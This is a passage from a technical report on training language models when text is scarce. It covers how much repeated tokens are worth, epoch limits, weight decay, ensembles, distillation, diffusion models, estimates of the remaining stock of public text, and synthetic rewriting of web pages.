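L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training examples including repeats, D is the number of unique examples, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Bryant refitted the formula to five published sets of language-model results. The formula's last term, which represents overfitting, doesn't include the number of epochs, so extra epochs never raise the predicted loss, but a larger model can. The two approaches therefore differ on whether too many epochs can themselves raise the loss. Other researchers have measured such increases, which favors a penalty that grows with repetition.

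### The value and cost of a repeated token

Whether repeated text is "almost as good as new" depends on what it is compared with. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare each repeated run with two others. The first is a single epoch on the same text, and the comparison shows how much a developer with no more text gains by continuing to train. The second is a run on new text with the same compute, and the comparison shows how much the developer loses by repeating text.

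They define the value of a repeated token as

value = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where D is the total number of training tokens and U_eq is the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in one epoch. A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as new ones, and 0 means that they are useless.

For example, a 59-million-parameter model reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte after two epochs on 25 billion tokens. According to the curve for new text, it would have needed 46.2 billion new tokens to reach that loss in one epoch. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion new ones, or 0.85 each. This estimate is imprecise because the curve is nearly flat at that point. A change in loss of 0.002, about the noise level in these experiments, would move the estimate to 0.63 or 1.12.

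Chai and Xiong's main experiment consisted of 175 runs on web text. The models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, for 1 to 16 epochs. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 at every ratio of tokens to parameters. After eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

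A value below zero means the model would have been better after a single epoch. Of the 80 repeated runs that could be compared with one epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. No formula that treats repetition as a smaller amount of new data can reproduce this, because the highest loss it can predict is the single-epoch loss, which it predicts when the repeats are worth nothing.

The cost of repetition, compared with new text at equal compute, follows one variable:

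z = (R − 1) × N/U

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

Here R counts all epochs, so R − 1 is the number of epochs after the first. N includes the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. Because the exponent is close to 1, the extra loss is almost proportional to z, which also appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty.

Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones:

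critical epoch count = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The table gives this count for two training lengths. The last two columns use the formula for extra loss and leave out the embeddings. Including them would raise the figures for small models.

| Training tokens per parameter | Critical epoch count | Extra loss from 4 epochs | Extra loss from 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.012 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 10.6 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

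The measured counts were 10.0 to 11.8 at 300 tokens per parameter but only 4.0 to 5.3 at 20 or fewer, so the formula's estimates are slightly too high for shorter runs. For the same number of epochs, a longer run has more unique text per parameter, which makes z smaller. The value of new text also falls as training gets longer, but the harm from repetition falls faster, so longer runs can use more epochs.

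These counts are much lower than the effective-data formula implies. With R* at 15, repeated tokens keep at least half the value of new ones until about 25 epochs, whatever the ratio of tokens to parameters. Part of the gap is probably due to regularization, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. R* also varies between experiments. Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to their own runs and got 7.8, which puts the half-value point at about 13 epochs and limits effective data to less than 9 times the unique data. The rule that repeating data for four epochs does little harm is better supported than any particular estimate of how many epochs are too many.

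According to Chai and Xiong's fit, when the amount of unique text is fixed, model size and epochs should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. The loss stops improving near the critical epoch count. With 1 billion unique tokens, this happens at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs beyond such a point, but they considered a wider range of models than Chai and Xiong did. Their winning 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 0.7 tokens per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong's main experiment did not go below 5. Chai and Xiong agree that any further gain would have to come from larger models outside their range.

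### Do larger models tolerate more repetition?

Studies have seemed to disagree about whether larger models can train for more epochs. Chai and Xiong show that the answer depends on what the researchers keep the same as the model grows:

| Held fixed | Model sizes | What happens as the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion parameters | The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to 4 |
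| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters | On web text, the best number of epochs stays near 4 |
| 20 training tokens per parameter, half of them from text repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters | The extra loss falls by about a third on web text and a fifth on code |

The variable z explains all of these results. If every model gets the same unique text, z grows in proportion to model size, so larger models overfit sooner. If unique text grows with the model, N/U stays almost constant, and so does the best number of epochs.

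In the last row, larger models appear to suffer less from repetition, mostly because embeddings make up a smaller share of their parameters. The total number of parameters was 1.71 times the number without embeddings in the smallest model and 1.08 times in the largest. This advantage should mostly disappear at larger scales, where embeddings are a small part of every model.

Earlier findings fit the same explanation. Xue and colleagues (2023) gave models of different sizes the same unique text and found that repetition hurt larger models more. Muennighoff and colleagues' result for four epochs, at about 20 tokens per parameter, corresponds to a z of about 0.6 and an extra loss of only 0.01 bits per byte.

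Training a model ten times as large on the same text for the same number of epochs multiplies z by ten. The best number of epochs for a small model therefore applies to a larger one only if the amount of unique text also grows.

Qin and colleagues (2026) report that repeated tokens become less valuable as tokens per parameter increase, while Chai and Xiong find the opposite. Qin and colleagues inferred the values from a fitted formula and adjusted weight decay for each run. When Chai and Xiong inferred values from a formula instead of using measured curves, they found no consistent trend, because small errors in the predicted loss produced large errors in the value. Neither study shows which trend holds with both measured curves and tuned weight decay.

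### GPT-2's repeated text and the limits of scale

These formulas can narrow down how much better the newer text in Gundlach's comparison was. He assumed that GPT-2 made ten passes over 10 billion tokens. The critical epoch count for GPT-2 Small, with about 800 tokens per parameter, is about 13. Ten passes is below that, so the repeated tokens were worth more than half as much as new ones, and the 100 billion training tokens were worth at least 55 billion new ones. Better text would then account for a factor of at least 5.5 in the apparent tenfold saving.

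GPT-2 XL had about 67 tokens per parameter, and its critical epoch count is about 7. Ten passes exceed that count, so its training tokens were worth less than 55 billion new ones. The apparent saving of 3 to 4 times therefore shrinks to about 2 times or less.

The effective-data formula gives about 8 for the small model and 2 to 3 for the large one. With either formula, the small model's result is above Gundlach's estimate of 2 to 4, while the large model's is in the lower half of that range or below it. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain why newer text helped the small model so much more. The estimates also depend on his guess about the number of passes and on a single benchmark.

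They also extrapolate the formulas beyond the training runs behind those formulas. Chai and Xiong's ratios go no higher than 300 tokens per parameter, and their largest model has 2 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues checked their recommendations with models of up to 5 billion parameters, but trained the largest for only two epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' models, with 8.7 billion parameters and about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, are still the largest used to study these formulas. Fang and colleagues trained slightly larger models on repeated text to compare filters, but the largest training runs of 2025 used tens of thousands of times as much compute.

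### Repeating a small part of the data many times

A dataset can consist mostly of new text and still contain some documents many times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* and found that repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the damage from repeated data in terms of compute. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, taking 90 percent of the tokens from new documents and 10 percent from a smaller pool of repeated documents. As they increased the number of repeats, they shrank the pool to keep the repeated share constant.

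The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the 344-million-parameter model, and about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model. A likely reason is that a few repeats are nearly as useful as new text, while memorizing a tiny pool takes little of the model's capacity. A pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up capacity that the model needs for other text. A similar peak appeared in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect may not be specific to language models.

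At its worst, repetition raised the loss by only a few percent, but loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even this small increase was equivalent to losing a substantial share of the compute. The largest model did no better than one trained entirely on new text with 67 percent of the compute. Replacing the repeated tokens with new text would therefore have had a compute multiplier of about 1.5. If the repeated tokens had been useless but not harmful, the multiplier would have been only about 1.1.

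These figures are uncertain because Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted their curve for new text to only six runs. Their formula for the worst number of repeats also can't hold for very large models. It makes that number almost inversely proportional to model size, so above about 60 billion parameters it gives less than one repeat.

Chai and Xiong found that z alone does not predict how much harm repeating part of a dataset does. Their formula for whole datasets overstated the harm about fourfold when they applied it to a repeated subset. How they spread the repeats also mattered. In one comparison, they kept the amount of unique text and the total number of repeats the same but concentrated the repeats on fewer samples. This raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte, a small but consistent effect.

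The spacing of the repeats made a much larger difference. Training on the same section several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Changing the order of the sections within each epoch had almost no effect.

How much repetition is useful also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. In general, sources with more predictable tokens tolerated less repetition. A developer who repeats every source in a mixture equally often may therefore repeat the code too much and the books too little.

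### Near-duplicates

All these formulas need a count of unique tokens, but two documents can contain the same information in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that such documents act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

Researchers took 1,000 web documents and altered each one, for example by translating it into French or changing some of its letters. For models of different sizes, they calculated how training on the original and on the altered version would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated documents. In stronger models, they were clearly more alike. A translation can therefore add new information for a small model but mostly repeat what a large one has already learned.

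Larger datasets also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million deduplicated documents from FineWeb-Edu into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbor. In samples of over 10 million documents, the distance between neighbors shrank much faster with sample size than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a synthetic dataset, this happened at about a tenth of that size, which suggests that generated text may be less varied than its length implies.

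To estimate the effect on training, they used exact copies in place of near-duplicates, because the models they could train were too small to recognize when documents had the same meaning. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents, so that some documents were repeated. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but more harm to larger ones, as expected when the amount of unique text is fixed.

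The experiment does not directly show that near-duplicates harm large models. Kazdan and colleagues describe exact copies as a worst case. But if near-duplicates act like copies, a dataset has fewer effectively unique tokens for a strong model than for a weak one. Removing near-duplicates could then help more at larger scales, which would work against the tendency of strict filters to lose their advantage as runs grow.

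### Fine-tuning on worked reasoning

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that repeated examples can be better than new ones when developers train a pretrained model on long, step-by-step solutions to problems. With the same amount of compute, more epochs on a smaller set of solutions could give better results than fewer epochs on a larger set.

Developers already repeat such data. The Llama 3 team used multiple epochs in this stage, and the Olmo 3 team trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples. The finding doesn't contradict the pretraining results, because fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from a lot of text. But it means developers should not use a critical epoch count from pretraining to decide how often to repeat worked solutions.

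## How much better algorithms can get from a fixed dataset

The limits on repeating text depend on the training recipe as well as the data. With Chai and Xiong's recipe and 500 million unique tokens, for example, the predicted loss is lowest at about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, within the range of models they studied. A developer with more compute than that needs a different recipe to benefit from the extra compute.

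When the dataset is fixed, the data multiplier is a better measure of progress than the compute multiplier. A recipe that uses 20 times as much compute to match the results of training on three times as much text makes little sense for a developer who can collect more text, but it may be the only way to get a better model when there is no more text.

### 200 million tokens and no compute limit

Kim and colleagues, who estimated the 5.17-fold data saving mentioned earlier, first trained models with a standard recipe on 200 million tokens of web text. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size but left weight decay at its usual value of 0.1. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

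They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for models with 600 million or more, over 30 times the usual setting. With these values, larger models always did better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model on this much text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was within about 0.04 of that limit. The curve predicted the losses of two models trained later, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, to within 0.01, so estimating the limit does not require much extrapolation.

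Each model size needed its own settings. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones when Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay for every size. When they trained every size for 16 epochs, the number tuned for the smallest model, the gains from larger models leveled off much sooner. A researcher who skipped this tuning could wrongly conclude that large models are useless when text is scarce.

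Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text with different random starting values and data orderings. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that any of several features can often predict the same text. A single model tends to rely on one of these features, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

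Ensembles work best with different training settings than single models do. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member then overfits slightly, but the members make different errors, which partly cancel when their predictions are averaged. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated limit is 3.17.

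### From losses to data multipliers

A drop from 3.75 to 3.17 looks modest for a fivefold saving in data. The reason is that the standard recipe improves slowly as text is added. According to Kim and colleagues' fits, its loss approaches a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens raised to a power of about −0.235. Taking 1.92 as the floor, the data multiplier for a recipe with loss L is approximately

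data multiplier = ((3.75 − 1.92)/(L − 1.92))^(1/0.235)

For a loss of 3.17, this gives a multiplier of about 5.1, close to the published 5.17. The power 1/0.235 is about 4.3, so reducing the loss above the floor by a third has the same effect as using about 5.6 times as much text. The power also magnifies errors. An error of 0.02 in the loss limit, about the most that the single-model limit varied between random seeds, would change the 5.1 multiplier by about 7 percent.

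The larger uncertainty comes from extrapolation. To get the data multiplier of 5.17, Kim and colleagues fitted curves to the results of ensembles of increasing size, fitted another curve to the limits of those curves, and compared the result with a curve for the standard recipe. They advise treating such limits as rough estimates. Their measured results are more reliable. The best single model had a data multiplier of 2.09, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reached 3.75.

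The savings stayed about the same in repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. All the recipes improved at similar rates with more text and seemed to approach similar floors, which would keep the data multiplier constant at any scale. However, each curve is based on only four amounts of text, and the largest is thousands of times smaller than the datasets used to train leading models.

The improvement also appeared on benchmarks that Kim and colleagues did not use for tuning. On three easy tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, their best ensemble scored 9 percentage points higher on average than the best model trained with the standard recipe. On a broader set of seven benchmarks, the lead was more than 6 points, though none of the models scored much above chance on two of them.

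### Why stronger weight decay helps

At every training step, weight decay shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. A parameter stays large only if gradients from the text keep pushing it in the same direction. Patterns that appear in many documents provide that push throughout an epoch, while the peculiarities of one passage provide it only when the model trains on that passage again.

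When the 1.4-billion-parameter model trains at its highest learning rate, a weight decay of 3.2 would shrink a parameter that receives no gradient updates to about 8 percent of its size over one epoch of about 800 steps. The usual weight decay of 0.1 would leave it at about 92 percent. Much of what the model memorized from a single passage could therefore fade before the model sees that passage again. This calculation is simplified, because weight decay also affects how quickly the model learns. In practice, with strong weight decay, the loss falls more slowly at first and then drops rapidly near the end, as the learning rate approaches zero.

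Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect with their formula for the overfitting penalty. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty's coefficient by about 70 percent, and raising it to 3.0 reduced the coefficient by more than 96 percent. Switching from FineWeb to the more strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu changed the coefficient by only about 5 percent. In these experiments, how well a model tolerated repetition depended much more on the training recipe than on which of the two datasets was used.

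In single-epoch training, where no text is repeated, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. Stronger weight decay also reduces the penalty for repetition, so it gives a lower loss overall only once that reduction outweighs the increase. According to the formula, this happens at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens and about 10^19 FLOP with 500 million.

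Lovelace and colleagues checked these predictions by training the best model and number of epochs that the formula recommended for each setting:

| Unique tokens | Compute | Perplexity with weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity with weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 23.13 | 20.34 |
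| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 250 million tokens and the usual weight decay, more than tripling the compute barely changed the loss. With stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as compute increased, and at 5 × 10^18 FLOP it was already lower than the usual weight decay achieved at any of the three compute budgets. The compute multiplier there may not be finite, because training with the usual weight decay may never reach the same loss, however much compute is used.

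The best weight decay rises with compute and falls with the number of unique tokens. With 100 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 3.0 becomes the best of the four values tested once compute reaches about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. With 400 million, it is not the best at any compute level studied. These thresholds may not apply to other training recipes, because Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned it together with weight decay.

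### Putting an ensemble's gains into one model

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore used distillation to transfer the ensemble's advantage to a single model. They sampled text from eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

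The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36, and the best 300-million-parameter model trained directly on the original text 3.57. So distillation kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement in a model an eighth of the size. By the formula above, the new model has a data multiplier of about 2.8, compared with 3.1 for the ensemble.

A student model could outperform the teacher that generated its extra text. With a single 300-million-parameter teacher, a student of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained directly. Students needed the original text too. In a smaller comparison, where the teacher's loss was 3.71, a student trained only on generated text reached 4.07, and one trained on equal amounts of generated and original text reached 3.44.

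The teacher had learned everything from the same 200 million tokens, so the generated text contained no new facts, and the gain must come from getting more out of those tokens. Counting all synthetic text as better data would therefore understate algorithmic progress, because it would attribute this gain to the data instead of the algorithm.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In Q Labs' Slowrun, everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of FineWeb, with no limit on time or compute.

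The contest's data multiplier rose from about 2.4 at the start to 10 within a few weeks. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, reached a level of performance that a standard model would normally need 1 billion tokens to match. In an online discussion, a participant speaking for the project said it had adopted both strong regularization and ensembling from Kim and colleagues' work.

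The tenfold saving does not mean that the contest's methods are twice as good as those behind the estimate of 5.17, because the contest uses half as much text and a different reference model. One reader in the same discussion questioned using the speedrun's program as a reference, since contestants had designed it for speed. The reply was that this program also learns much more from each token than the original NanoGPT. The contest's multiplier would therefore be larger if measured against the original.

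The multiplier has since reached about 12.9, with a method that also needs less compute than a conventional ensemble. The method produces several different models from one training run by raising the learning rate while lowering weight decay, and vice versa. Each model learns from the one before it, and the final predictions give more weight to the models that do best on held-out text.

With 1.8-billion-parameter models, this method needed only about 56 epochs of training to match a strong ensemble that took 256. That reduces the compute from about 2.8 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a compute multiplier of about 4.6 with the dataset unchanged. An improvement can therefore save compute in the usual sense even when the text is fixed, provided that the older method can reach the same loss.

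### Diffusion language models

Another way to learn more from repeated text is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it, so every epoch presents the same problems. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the visible text on both sides. The share of hidden tokens varies each time, from almost none to almost all.

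A passage of 10 tokens gives a left-to-right model 10 prediction problems. A masked diffusion model can be trained to predict any of the 10 tokens, with each of the other nine either visible or hidden, which makes 10 × 2^9, or 5,120, problems. The model rarely sees the same problem twice, which makes memorization harder. But the extra problems are closely related, so they help far less than 512 times as much text would.

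This variety also makes the task harder, because a diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in any order, while most uses of a language model need only one order. Training hides about half of the tokens on average, so each pass provides only about half as many predictions to learn from as it would for a left-to-right model. With plenty of new text, a left-to-right model usually makes better use of the same compute.

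Diffusion models can overtake left-to-right models when text is scarce, according to two studies from 2025, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues) and *Diffusion Language Models Are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues). Left-to-right models lead during the early epochs, then start to overfit while diffusion models keep improving. Ni and colleagues found that the crossover comes later with more unique text and earlier with larger models. This would be expected if overfitting by the left-to-right model causes the crossover, because more text delays overfitting and more parameters bring it on sooner.

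The comparison depends on how well the researchers trained the left-to-right models. Kim and colleagues point out that this line of work does not use strong regularization. Tuning weight decay alone gave their left-to-right models a data multiplier of about 2, so some of diffusion's apparent advantage could come from a weak baseline. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to a left-to-right model's inputs or parameters did not close the gap, but adding noise does not replace tuning weight decay, much less using an ensemble.

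If a diffusion model takes hundreds of epochs to overtake a left-to-right model, a developer could use the same compute to train several well-regularized left-to-right models and average their predictions. The fair comparison is therefore between the best diffusion model and the best left-to-right ensemble, given the same text and total compute. A diffusion model's reported loss is also normally an upper bound on its true prediction error, so comparing losses directly can make it look worse than it is.

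Left-to-right models can also get some variety from the same text. Chai and Xiong tried splitting words into tokens differently on each pass. This helped only when they repeated the text many times, and it increased the number of tokens to process.

### What the data savings cost in compute

The compute for each of Kim and colleagues' recipes is approximate, calculated as C = 6ND from their published model sizes and numbers of epochs. The last column compares each recipe with the standard one, assuming the developer had enough extra text to reach the same loss with a 600-million-parameter model and four epochs.

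| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Data multiplier | Training compute | Compute relative to the standard recipe with enough text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 600 million parameters | 1 | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | about 2 |
| 300-million-parameter model taught by one of the same size | about 2.3 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | about 6 |
| 300-million-parameter model taught by an ensemble of eight | about 2.8 | 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP | about 20 |
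| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | about 12 |

The figures for the two taught models include training the teachers and generating the text. The data multipliers for these two models come from the approximate formula above. The figure for the ensemble of five assumes 16 epochs for each member. None of the figures include the many trial runs needed to find good settings.

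When more text is available, all of these recipes have a compute multiplier below 1, from about one-half for strong weight decay to one-twentieth for the model taught by an ensemble. A measure of algorithmic progress based on compute would therefore count them as a step backward if the dataset could grow, but as an unlimited gain if it were fixed.

The Slowrun's tenfold data saving also requires more compute. Training all ten of its models for one epoch takes about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, as much as training one model of the same size for a single pass over 1 billion tokens. Each further epoch adds the same amount. If the ensemble took 256 epochs in total, or about 26 per model, it used about 26 times as much compute as that single pass.

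Saving data does not always require so much extra compute. Kim and colleagues also trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of four models, each trained for four epochs on 4 billion tokens, scored an average of 40.4 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. One model trained once on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Counting repeats, the ensemble processed 64 billion tokens, so it used slightly less training compute as well as far less text.

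Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold data saving, but part of the saving comes from batch size, the number of examples processed at each step. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used batches eight times as large as the ensemble's. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, so they might have helped the larger run too.

The best batch size, like several other choices, depends on which resource is scarce. Large batches keep many chips busy and shorten training, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, small batches got more out of a fixed amount of text. Mixture-of-experts models also help more with scarce compute than with scarce text. Published estimates of their compute multiplier range from 2 to 20, but in Kim and colleagues' one test, such a model reached a loss of 3.577, compared with 3.587 for an ordinary model with the same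 number of active parameters, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Ensembles, by contrast, bring large gains when text is fixed, but they need much more compute, which is a serious drawback when compute is limited.

Some improvements reduce both the compute and the text needed for training. The speedrun's methods do this, so the Slowrun could use them as its starting point.

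The compute needed for the data-saving recipes also grows with the square of the dataset's size, if the number of parameters per token and the number of epochs stay the same. For 1 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment, the single model with strong weight decay would have 7 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest training runs of 2025. The ensemble of five would need about ten times as much.

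## Whether limited data will slow measured progress

The recipes that save the most data use a lot of extra compute, so a developer who can find more text will usually prefer to train on it. How long developers can keep doing this depends on the supply of text and on how fast training runs grow. Model-generated text could extend the supply, but it also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure.

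### How much public text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of public text written by people, and they updated the estimate in 2024. They put the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, at about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they give a median estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

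They then assumed that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting performance, but that repeating this text makes it worth three to five times its size. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

In 2024 the largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 33 in four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore give 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, they would reach the limit about a year earlier.

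The forecast depends heavily on how strictly developers filter their data. DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered dataset described earlier, contains 3.8 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web is about four times as large as Common Crawl, so the same filter might yield 15 trillion tokens from the whole indexed web. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes over that text would be enough for a training run of only about 10^27 FLOP, a few times the compute of the largest runs of 2025.

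New web pages will not help much, because Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to grow by at most 10 percent a year. Suppose it grows by 3 percent a year while training compute grows fourfold each year. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, each year's largest run needs twice as many tokens as the last. A developer who now uses all the suitable text once would need 1.9 passes after one year, 3.8 after two and 7.3 after three. Chai and Xiong found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones after about five passes. The developer would exceed that number within three years.

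Other sources of human data are large but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

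Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably overcome the data shortage with more efficient training, data other than text, and synthetic data.

### How developers generate training text

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, distinguishes two ways of generating text for pretraining. A developer can give a model a list of topics and have it write textbooks, articles or stories from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, a public dataset of this kind, has over 39 million documents. Alternatively, the developer can have the model rewrite an existing web page, for example as a clearer article or as questions and answers. The facts then come mostly from the page, and a small model can do the rewriting.

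In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rewrites each web document as a Wikipedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Training sequences come partly from the originals alone and partly from a mixture of originals and rewrites.

Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may come from packing information into fewer tokens. DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text plus Cosmopedia, which includes generated textbooks, and the model averaged 47.1 percent across 14 benchmarks. The average was 46.7 percent when simple summaries of web pages replaced Cosmopedia.

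### Is rewritten text better than repeated text?

DatologyAI also compared synthetic text with repetition. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5 percent |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2 percent |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2 percent |
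| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus rewritten versions of it | 49.2 percent |
| Web text plus text from DatologyAI's full method | 50.4 percent |

Rewriting clearly beat repetition. But repeating the text once was only 0.7 percentage points worse than using new text, so avoiding repetition cannot explain a gain of 3.7 or 4.9 points. The rewritten text must have helped in some other way.

Rewritten text may improve scores because it resembles the benchmarks more closely. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7 percent of web text is conversational, while rewriting often produces questions and answers. Adding more natural conversations to the training set improved scores only modestly, so style is probably just part of the explanation. The generating model may also have added knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for the continuations, which were generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a model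 trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. The company also sells data curation, so it has an interest in a favorable result.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* introduces SynPro, a method designed to let in less outside knowledge. SynPro uses reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter generator, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source document, and producing text that the model being pretrained has not yet learned. When that model stops improving, the researchers update the generator and use it to write new versions of the same documents.

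The main test used a 400-million-parameter model and 0.8 billion tokens of web text. Repeating the text until the model stopped improving gave the same benchmark score as one pass over 6.6 billion new tokens. SynPro gave the same score as 34.1 billion new tokens, 5.2 times as many as repetition, while the figure for an earlier rewriting method was 1.7 times. SynPro's advantage over repetition was smaller in larger models, at 3.7 times with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 times with 2 billion.

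The model that gives the faithfulness reward for reformatted text, such as questions and answers, rated 96 percent of SynPro's output as faithful, compared with 35 percent for the same generator before reinforcement learning. This rating is not independent, because SynPro had trained to satisfy that model. In a separate check that compared the names in each text with those in its source, 76 percent of SynPro's texts passed the threshold, compared with 62 percent of the original generator's. Without the faithfulness reward, the gain over repetition fell from 5.2 to 2.1 times, which suggests that most of the benefit did not come from facts the generator had learned elsewhere.

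The gain still depends on the test. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro averaged 58.6 percent, compared with 57.8 for a model trained on the same number of new tokens, but it scored lower on HellaSwag, 53.9 percent compared with 56.5. SynPro did much better on common-sense questions, which resemble the text it generates. The comparison leaves out the ensembles that Kim and colleagues used to learn more from fixed text, so it does not show whether rewriting is better than the best methods of repetition.

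*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares the two with a formula that counts each repeated or rewritten token as a fraction of a new token, from 0 to 1. Such a formula can describe how a fixed dataset approaches its limit, but not the benchmark results above, in which rewritten text was worth more than new web text.

### Synthetic text when new text is plentiful

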